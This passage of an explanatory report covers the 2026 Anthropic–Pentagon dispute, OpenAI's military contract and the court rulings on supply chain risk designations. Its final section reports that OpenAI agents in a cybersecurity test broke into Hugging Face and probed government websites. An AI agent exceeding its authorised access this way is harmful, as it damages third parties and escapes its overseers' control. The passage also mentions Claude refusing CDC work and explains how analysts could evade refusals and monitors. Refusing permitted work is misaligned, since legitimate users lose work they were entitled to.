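On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

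Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They were alternatives, so Hegseth did not have to carry out both. But a military that feared sabotage by a supplier would probably not want to force it to keep supplying them, so the threats look more like bargaining than a security assessment.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally,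 that would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. It excluded the company from national security systems, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The email makes it hard to believe that the two sides were far apart on the text. They disagreed more about who should have the final say, and by then they no longer trusted each other. Anthropic sued, and has since won in one federal court and lost in another.

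### What OpenAI and the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for the military's classified networks on 27 February, the day of the break, and published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

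That condition makes the ban much weaker than Anthropic's. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. Almost all the legal opinions thezvi had seen rejected that reading.

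OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models, which run only in the cloud. It keeps control of the safety software around them and has security-cleared staff working with the military. It argued that these arrangements protected its red lines better than Anthropic's original contract had. On 2 March it added a promise that nobody would intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying or using commercial data about them. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

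Critics doubted both points. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, reasoning that they would want the tools for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded Public First, a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

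OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and said it did not know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. Personal distrust may be part of the reason. A senior Pentagon official said of Amodei that "with him, it's ideological", according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026).

The Pentagon also wanted a model that would rarely refuse requests. Contract papers that it released in a court case defined OpenAI's "mission models" as having "minimal refusal rates" (The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026)). OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the language, but even so, the draft shows what the Pentagon asked for. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The later version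 has the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out the text beneath it.

The terms of the other suppliers are mostly secret. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It told the public little more than that the agreements allow "lawful operational use". Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about this in a July letter asking Hegseth for the full contracts (Warren (2026)). The "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February contract is entirely blacked out. The xAI and Google documents that The Intercept obtained have no such section, but the site was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, where one would expect to find it.

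### Contract terms, refusals and technical blocks

A company can limit how the military uses its model by writing restrictions into the contract, training the model to refuse some requests, or adding technical controls outside the model, such as screening software or running the model only in a data centre.

Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations and web browsing, and the government can buy these records without a warrant. Carson, whom thezvi quotes, imagined an analyst asking a model who had visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York. The analyst would not need a court's approval to ask this. Before AI, answering the question for a whole city took so much work that few analysts would have tried.

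Under a contract that allows all lawful uses, the analyst can go ahead. Anthropic's ban would forbid the search if it counted as mass surveillance, a term that American law does not define. But the ban would not physically prevent the search. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, as Judge Lin noted in the U.S. District Court's order. When asked whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he did not know, according to The Intercept. If Anthropic learned of the Tulsa search, it could sue, end the contract or withhold the next model. Until then, the ban would depend on Pentagon lawyers and officers choosing to follow it. Many would, since officials who knowingly break a contract can get into trouble, but outsiders could not check.

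OpenAI's clause names commercial data, so it looks stricter on this point. Carson tested it by playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. In that role, he argued that FISA treats surveillance as the interception of communications, so searching records the government has already bought is not surveillance. He also argued that a single search is not "tracking" or "monitoring", because those words imply following someone over time. Carson did not predict that officials would take this view, and he thought the clause would go beyond current law and improve on it if they applied it in good faith.

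A model trained to refuse certain requests would do so even on a closed network where the company cannot see how it is used. But the model has only the information the analyst gives it. If the analyst replaces names with device codes, or asks only for a program that matches two tables, the model may be unable to determine that the people are American or how the government got the data. Refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Both sides in the Anthropic talks seem to have believed that a company that accepted "all lawful uses" could no longer train its model to refuse lawful requests, which helps explain why they fought so hard over the phrase.

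Unlike a contract or a refusal, a screening program can detect that fifty harmless-looking searches in a week add up to a profile of one congregation, and then alert someone or cut off access. But whoever runs the program has to see the traffic. Claude Gov's monitor gave risk scores to prompts, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. (An early report that it could refuse requests does not match the undisputed facts in court.) OpenAI says it runs its own screening and can update it. That could stop the Tulsa search if OpenAI decided that the search crossed a red line and the Pentagon tolerated a supplier blocking something its own lawyers considered legal. Running the model only in the cloud makes it harder to put on board a drone, but it wouldn't prevent the Tulsa search, because analysts' database searches run in data centres anyway.

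Anthropic therefore had the clearer promise but almost no way to enforce it, while OpenAI says it can enforce its promise better, though that promise has more exceptions. The public can't judge which arrangement protects Americans better without seeing how the screening works.

### The Pentagon's case

Trump and Hegseth argued on constitutional grounds that decisions about war belong to the elected commander in chief, and that an unelected technology executive should not be able to veto them. Michael objected on practical grounds that the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a model they can't use for weapons work is a risk to that chain (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

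The practical argument is strongest on planning. A commander has to know in advance what a tool will do, and a vague term like "mass surveillance" leaves room for a dispute during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A commander under missile attack could not work that way. The Pentagon also buys from many companies, and if each wrote its own rules of war, soldiers would have to remember which rules applied to which software.

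Some of Michael's evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. He had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But a deployed model stays the same until the Pentagon tests and installs a new one, and the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could access the deployed model. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. In November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. He may have had its older terms in mind, because by the time of the break Anthropic was insisting on only two bans, both narrower than the ones he described.

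The Pentagon had also operated under the bans for some time. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, they had not hindered the military's use of its models. But the appeals court that sided with the government in September pointed to Claude's past refusals and Anthropic's control over training, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A customer may reasonably worry about the next version of a model even if the current one works as expected.

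A company should not decide how the country fights, as the constitutional argument holds, but an all-lawful-uses clause doesn't give voters that decision either. In practice, Pentagon lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may never learn what they decided. For example, when the government searches data it has bought, there is no warrant for a judge to review, and the person searched gets no notice.

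### Anthropic's case

Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so supplying Claude for them would endanger soldiers and civilians. This objection rests on the company's assessment of its own product, and it would no longer apply if the product improved enough. Amodei conceded that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

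The Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons itself and does not need a supplier's opinion. Testing is the right way to settle the question, but the Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. Anthropic published no test results with its statement. Its position also looks less principled given its 2025 contract, which listed "autonomous systems" among the areas where the company would help refine AI. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the limits the companies claimed, but the phrase could cover supply trucks as well as weapons.

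Amodei was concerned that surveillance law has fallen behind. Congress and the courts let officials buy data about Americans at a time when nobody could combine the scattered records of millions of people into individual profiles, which AI can now do automatically. Better models would not resolve this concern, because they would produce more complete profiles.

Even if all of this is true, one can still ask why a company should fill the gap. Anthropic's best answer is that it was deciding only for itself. Any seller may decline a sale, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic as it would any unsuitable supplier, though this took time. According to MeriTalk, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors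 by June 2026.

The answer would be weaker if there were only one good supplier, or if all of them refused together, because their terms would then work like a law nobody had voted for. That isn't the case now, with eight companies on the classified networks. OpenAI did not exchange information with Anthropic during the talks, because it believed antitrust law forbade it. The Defense Production Act also limits Anthropic's right to decline, though how far the Act reaches is unsettled.

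### Are AI companies like arms makers?

A company that builds a missile does not choose the target, nor should it. The Pentagon's position is that, by the same reasoning, a company that sells the military an AI model should leave its use to the military.

Arms makers keep some control over what they sell, which weakens the parallel with AI companies. The armed services have been asking Congress for more freedom to repair their own equipment, and both the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence bill include "right to repair" provisions. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubts that major reforms will survive in the final version, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. The military objects to arms makers' restrictions for the same reason it objects to Anthropic's, although arms makers mostly want to protect their income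 and Anthropic was defending a principle.

Arms makers also tell their customers what a product can't safely do. An aircraft, for example, comes with limits on speed and load. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons resembles such a limit, except that an air force may knowingly exceed a speed limit in an emergency, while Anthropic wanted a binding promise. Its ban on mass surveillance has no counterpart in an aircraft manual because it is a judgement about what a government should do to its citizens, and here the comparison with arms makers favours the Pentagon more. But unlike a missile, which has one use that buyer and seller both know, a general-purpose model can do clerical work and also search through a city's phone records. A seller who objects to one use therefore can't avoid it by declining to build a product for it.

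The industry had faced this question in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors and did not designate Google a supply chain risk. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge, and that July it signed one of the $200 million agreements. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on "military and warfare" uses the year before. These reversals suggest that a company's principles are a poor long-term safeguard, since the company can change them whenever it likes. The Maven episode also shows that the Pentagon can manage when one of the world's largest AI companies refuses to work on a project.

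### What Congress has left to the contracts

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but did not want the company in charge of privacy. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia argued in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that a few people at the military and an AI company should not decide in private contract talks how far the government may watch Americans. He blamed Congress, which has not passed the privacy protections that would make such bargaining unnecessary. Officials who think companies should not set policy ought to like this argument, since a statute would take the decision away from the companies, though it would also take it away from the Pentagon.

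No American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out to Hegseth. In June 2026 several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI. The Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee included much of one of these bills, by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, in its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The draft would require that human operators can supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, that the weapons record how they chose their targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. It would forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon but would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would do.

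The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to take full advantage of them, so it would regulate what Anthropic refused to supply. The Arms Control Association says the draft is less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' bills. Congress has thus come closest to legislating on weapons, where the Pentagon already had a directive, and has done less about the data the government buys, where the law gives Americans little protection.

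The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defence bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and the Democrats' midterm victories had made its passage less certain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). OpenAI said in July that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

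If Congress did restrict the analysis of bought data, the Tulsa search would no longer be lawful. The contract of every supplier that accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" language would therefore immediately stop allowing it.

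## May the government punish a company that refuses its terms?

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon, each designating the company a supply chain risk under a different law, and it had to challenge them in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation and cancelled it, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

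Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. The courts had to decide whether it could go further, and whether it had done so because of the company's public statements or its refusal to sign the contract. The motive mattered because the Constitution protects a company's speech much more strongly than its bargaining position.

### Two laws and two definitions of risk

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks through malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies across the government a similar power under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes that power as rarely used.

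| | Section 3252 (2011) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
| Whom it covers | Suppliers of technology for the military's national security systems | Suppliers of information technology to the agency, directly or through contractors |
| The risk | "An adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | A person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
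| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Much the same |
| Safeguards | Officials must tell congressional committees which milder measures they considered | The agency must warn the supplier and let it respond, but can postpone this if national security is urgent |
| What follows | The Pentagon can exclude the supplier from those systems | The agency can exclude the supplier from its contracts and subcontracts |
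| Where to sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |

The definitions are similar, but section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, and the matching passage of the 2018 Act uses neither word. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions on the older law described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". That description does not easily fit an American software company with a top secret clearance. The 2018 Act is easier to apply to such a company.

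Section 3252 also limits court review when the secretary keeps his reasons secret. Lawfare published an analysis arguing that Anthropic had several ways around this limit. In the end the government filed its whole record on the public docket, so the judge could examine its reasons in full.

### The four-page memorandum

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she decided nearly every claim in Anthropic's favour. She ruled without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered. She reviewed Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, and the formal designation under section 3252.

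The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, no federal agency had documented a supply chain concern about the company before the announcement.

Michael wrote that Anthropic might interfere with Claude in wartime and that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He also explained how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat. He complained about Anthropic's terms and its questions about an operation, and added that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

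By the summer, government lawyers had dropped the claim about wartime interference and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of Claude. But they conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that officials did not trust it.

### Was it retaliation for speech?

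To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The government argued that statements connected to contract talks are not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because the talks concerned how far the government may use AI for surveillance and war, which is a matter of public concern. Amodei had discussed the subject in an essay in January and in a *New York Times* interview in February. As evidence of motive, Lin cited Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", Trump's description of a "radical left, woke company", and the complaints about the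 press in Michael's memorandum.

Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the two bans for about two years without treating them as a security problem, and officials first mentioned a designation after the dispute had become public. Michael was also still trying to close a deal after Hegseth had signed the designation. And the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon, so accepting the terms could not have removed the risk.

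That last point seriously weakens the government's security argument. Hegseth's ultimatum would have spared the company if it signed. An official who believes a supplier may sabotage its product would not usually stop worrying because the supplier signed a contract.

The evidence that Hegseth acted because of the company's speech is weaker. He made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract. The two years of calm prove little, since the Pentagon had not yet asked Anthropic to drop its bans. Lin read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as a complaint about public pressure, but Trump's post also complained about the company's terms of service. No AI company refused the same terms without publicly objecting, so there is no case to compare with Anthropic's. Lin's reading is reasonable, particularly because Michael listed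 the press coverage among his reasons, but a judge could conclude from the same documents that officials were angry about a failed negotiation.

Lin also had to decide how much freedom the government had as a customer. Courts give the government more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over the public's, and they weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights. She held that this rule did not apply because the government had gone beyond what a customer does by barring Anthropic from every agency and ordering other firms to stop doing business with it. She added that Anthropic would have won under the rule anyway. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

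### The claims about fair process and legal authority

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. Damage to a reputation brings in this protection only when a legal right is lost too. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court protected people whom officials could publicly list as excessive drinkers, because the listing also made it illegal to sell them alcohol. The government had labelled Anthropic a danger to the country, and the company had lost its right to compete for federal work.

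Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse this, because the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new model. An earlier exchange would probably have helped too, because Anthropic could have corrected the main mistake in Michael's memorandum by explaining that it has no access to installed models. Lin relied on a ruling from nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Pentagon should have given the technology company Hesai notice and a chance to reply before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

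Anthropic's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act concerned whether Hegseth had the legal authority to act and whether he gave real reasons. His ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest to strike down. Government lawyers admitted no statute authorised it and asked Lin to assume he could not have meant it, but would not agree to a court order blocking it. Meanwhile, several law firms had warned clients who worked for the Pentagon to reconsider their dealings with the company.

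On the designation, Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She reasoned that the statute would hardly restrict officials if they could treat stubborn bargaining as a sign of sabotage.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, although he was negotiating with the company. The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

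She concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Besides Michael's email, she cited the government's shifting explanations. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his second declaration, filed a week later, omitted this claim. Officials had also kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The government never explained why it would accept help from a suspected saboteur.

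Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised him to order every agency to stop using a company's products. Judge Lin found that the company had cited a few procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president lacked the power. She still stopped the agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliatory and Anthropic had received no hearing. The ruling leaves open whether a president could order the whole government to drop a supplier for a neutral reason and after fair notice.

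Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and nine agencies' orders to cut ties with Anthropic. She also refused a short pause the government had requested, according to National Law Review (2026).

### Why the appeals court disagreed

The case over the 2018 Act went less well for Anthropic from the beginning. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). But Anthropic told Judge Lin that, without court protection, the government's actions together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related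 customers, and billions of dollars in 2026.

On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for the majority and Henderson dissenting. The main dispute was over the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that because the word ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code, it must also refer to hostile acts. The majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic quotes that line in its later petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

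There is a good argument for this reading. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the acts on the list, so it may have meant the others to count even without malice. A commander whose model fails also faces the same problem whether a spy corrupted it or its maker objects on principle. Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar argument against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the maker of a vital AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

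Every software supplier arranges, operates or controls its product, so if motive is irrelevant, the definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills, would now count as a risk. The logistics example is doubtful because the Act is about information technology, but the cloud provider does control its service. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work. The majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's argument on that point, so the requirement may not restrain officials much.

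The majority relied on Anthropic's control over training, Claude's past refusals, and the company's concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. The Pentagon tests each new version itself, which reduces the risk from training. The refusals are better evidence because they show that training choices can affect whether a customer gets its work done.

On fair process, the majority excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It also held that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision, noting that Anthropic's eventual response had not. That may be true, but by this reasoning an official who has made up his mind owes a company less of a hearing than one who is still open to persuasion.

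The judges agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation. In their view, Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed. They had hinted at this in the April order by describing Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

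Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" it, but this is probably a slip for "did not". The majority concluded that Anthropic fell within the definition, and Anthropic cites her dissent in its own support.

### How can both rulings stand?

The two decisions do not contradict each other on the main statutory question because they concern different laws. A company can be a person who may "manipulate" a product under one law and not be an "adversary" who may "subvert" a military system under the other. The D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's ruling because the statutes use different words.

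The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile because the courts disagree about why Hegseth made the designations. Lin considered the section 3252 designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's commercial ban, which were much broader and more angrily worded, while the appeals court reviewed only the designation under the 2018 Act. A judge could consistently find that the broad measures were retaliation and the narrow one was not. But Lin also found evidence of retaliation in the papers for the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth issued at the same time as the one the appeals court upheld.

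Neither court has to follow the other. The D.C. Circuit is a higher court than Lin's, but its rulings do not bind her because appeals from her California court go to the Ninth Circuit. A district judge's rulings do not bind an appeals court either. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Congress sent challenges under the 2018 Act directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore could not challenge both designations before one judge. This favours the government, which can designate a company under both laws and needs only one designation to survive.

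### What contractors may do now

A boot supplier to the army may again use Claude for unrelated commercial work, because Lin cancelled Hegseth's ban. The designation under the 2018 Act still affects work that companies do for the Pentagon. Contractors whose agreements include two standard clauses on the Act may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in performing the contract, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether that includes using Claude to prepare the boot supplier's invoices to the army depends on the contract and the circumstances, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

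Government lawyers told Lin in March that contractors could use Claude for other agencies and private customers, and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But they were describing the section 3252 designation, which Lin has since cancelled. A contractor can't safely assume that the same permissions apply under the 2018 Act.

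Contracting offices have added to the confusion by asking companies to certify their use of Anthropic's products in inconsistent terms. The National Law Review warned in the summer that a truthful answer on one contract may therefore be wrong on another. Many companies will probably find it easier to avoid Claude altogether than to track its use contract by contract, so Anthropic can lose business that the designation does not legally restrict. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries after the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon.

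### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

The government has broad freedom to choose its contractors, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1940. Lin's order expressly leaves the Pentagon free to decline Anthropic's products or move to another provider by lawful means. Her limit applies to actions that go beyond choosing what the government itself buys. The government can refuse to renew a contract, but if it tells a boot supplier which accounting software to use, it is trying to regulate private business.

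The Supreme Court held in 1996 that, even in ordinary purchasing, the government may not freely end a contract to punish a contractor's speech. That protection is hard to use because an official who wants to punish a critic can let the contract expire, say that a competitor offered better value, and leave no record of the real reason. Anthropic had an unusually good case because Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons on social media.

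The government's best argument for needing more than its ordinary buying power is that the Pentagon can stop buying Claude directly and still receive it inside another company's product. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not raised this concern and that existing procurement rules restrict the use of barred subcontractors. The Pentagon could also write a ban on Claude into a particular contract. Its lawyers told Lin in March that it might, under some other authority, tell contractors not to use Claude even where the designation allowed it.

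The Pentagon can use a contract clause, which applies to one purchase, without calling anyone a threat to the country. A designation applies across the Pentagon's contracts and leads the company's other customers to see it as a danger. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes designation much easier because officials no longer have to find that a supplier intends harm. A company that keeps control over its software and refuses the Pentagon's terms can now be excluded under the 2018 Act if officials also find exclusion necessary. A court may still block the exclusion if it finds that officials were using it to punish speech.

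### The request for a new hearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all of the court's active judges. It argues in the petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the notice Congress required, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on fair process, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

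The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's broad definition of a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as such a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The government could answer that Hegseth has used the law against one company in wartime, and that judges can deal with any abuses.

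Before the September ruling, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included libertarian groups, former judges, technology trade associations, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians also urged the full court to take the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

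Courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they are better evidence that the court is willing to correct its panels than that it will do so here.

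The petition was still pending in late November. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, that would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but Hegseth's designation of Anthropic would remain in force unless the judges suspended or overturned it. A win on fair process alone might also bring Anthropic only limited relief. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had denied the company a proper hearing, but left the label in place while officials reconsidered.

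In California the government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal Lin's final ruling. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed both cases in mid-November and did not mention an appeal. The government's earlier appeal against Lin's temporary order has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit since April at both sides' request, and the final ruling has probably made it pointless.

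## Who answers when a company's AI causes harm?

The Pentagon shut Anthropic out of its contracts within days of a failed negotiation, but officials have moved more slowly against companies whose AI has entered other people's computers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into or probed the systems of companies, universities and governments while developers were training or testing the agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The OpenAI cases are the best documented.

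### What OpenAI's agents did, and who found out

In July about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, and it told the public later that month. It then let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour for six days. METR took no payment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

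On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also collected public information from websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It had notified the agencies in the preceding weeks and said none of this was a breach. The same day Transluce, an independent research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce found the evidence on the open web and passed it to OpenAI. The Education Department found no effect on its systems, and the SEC knew of no unauthorised access to private information.

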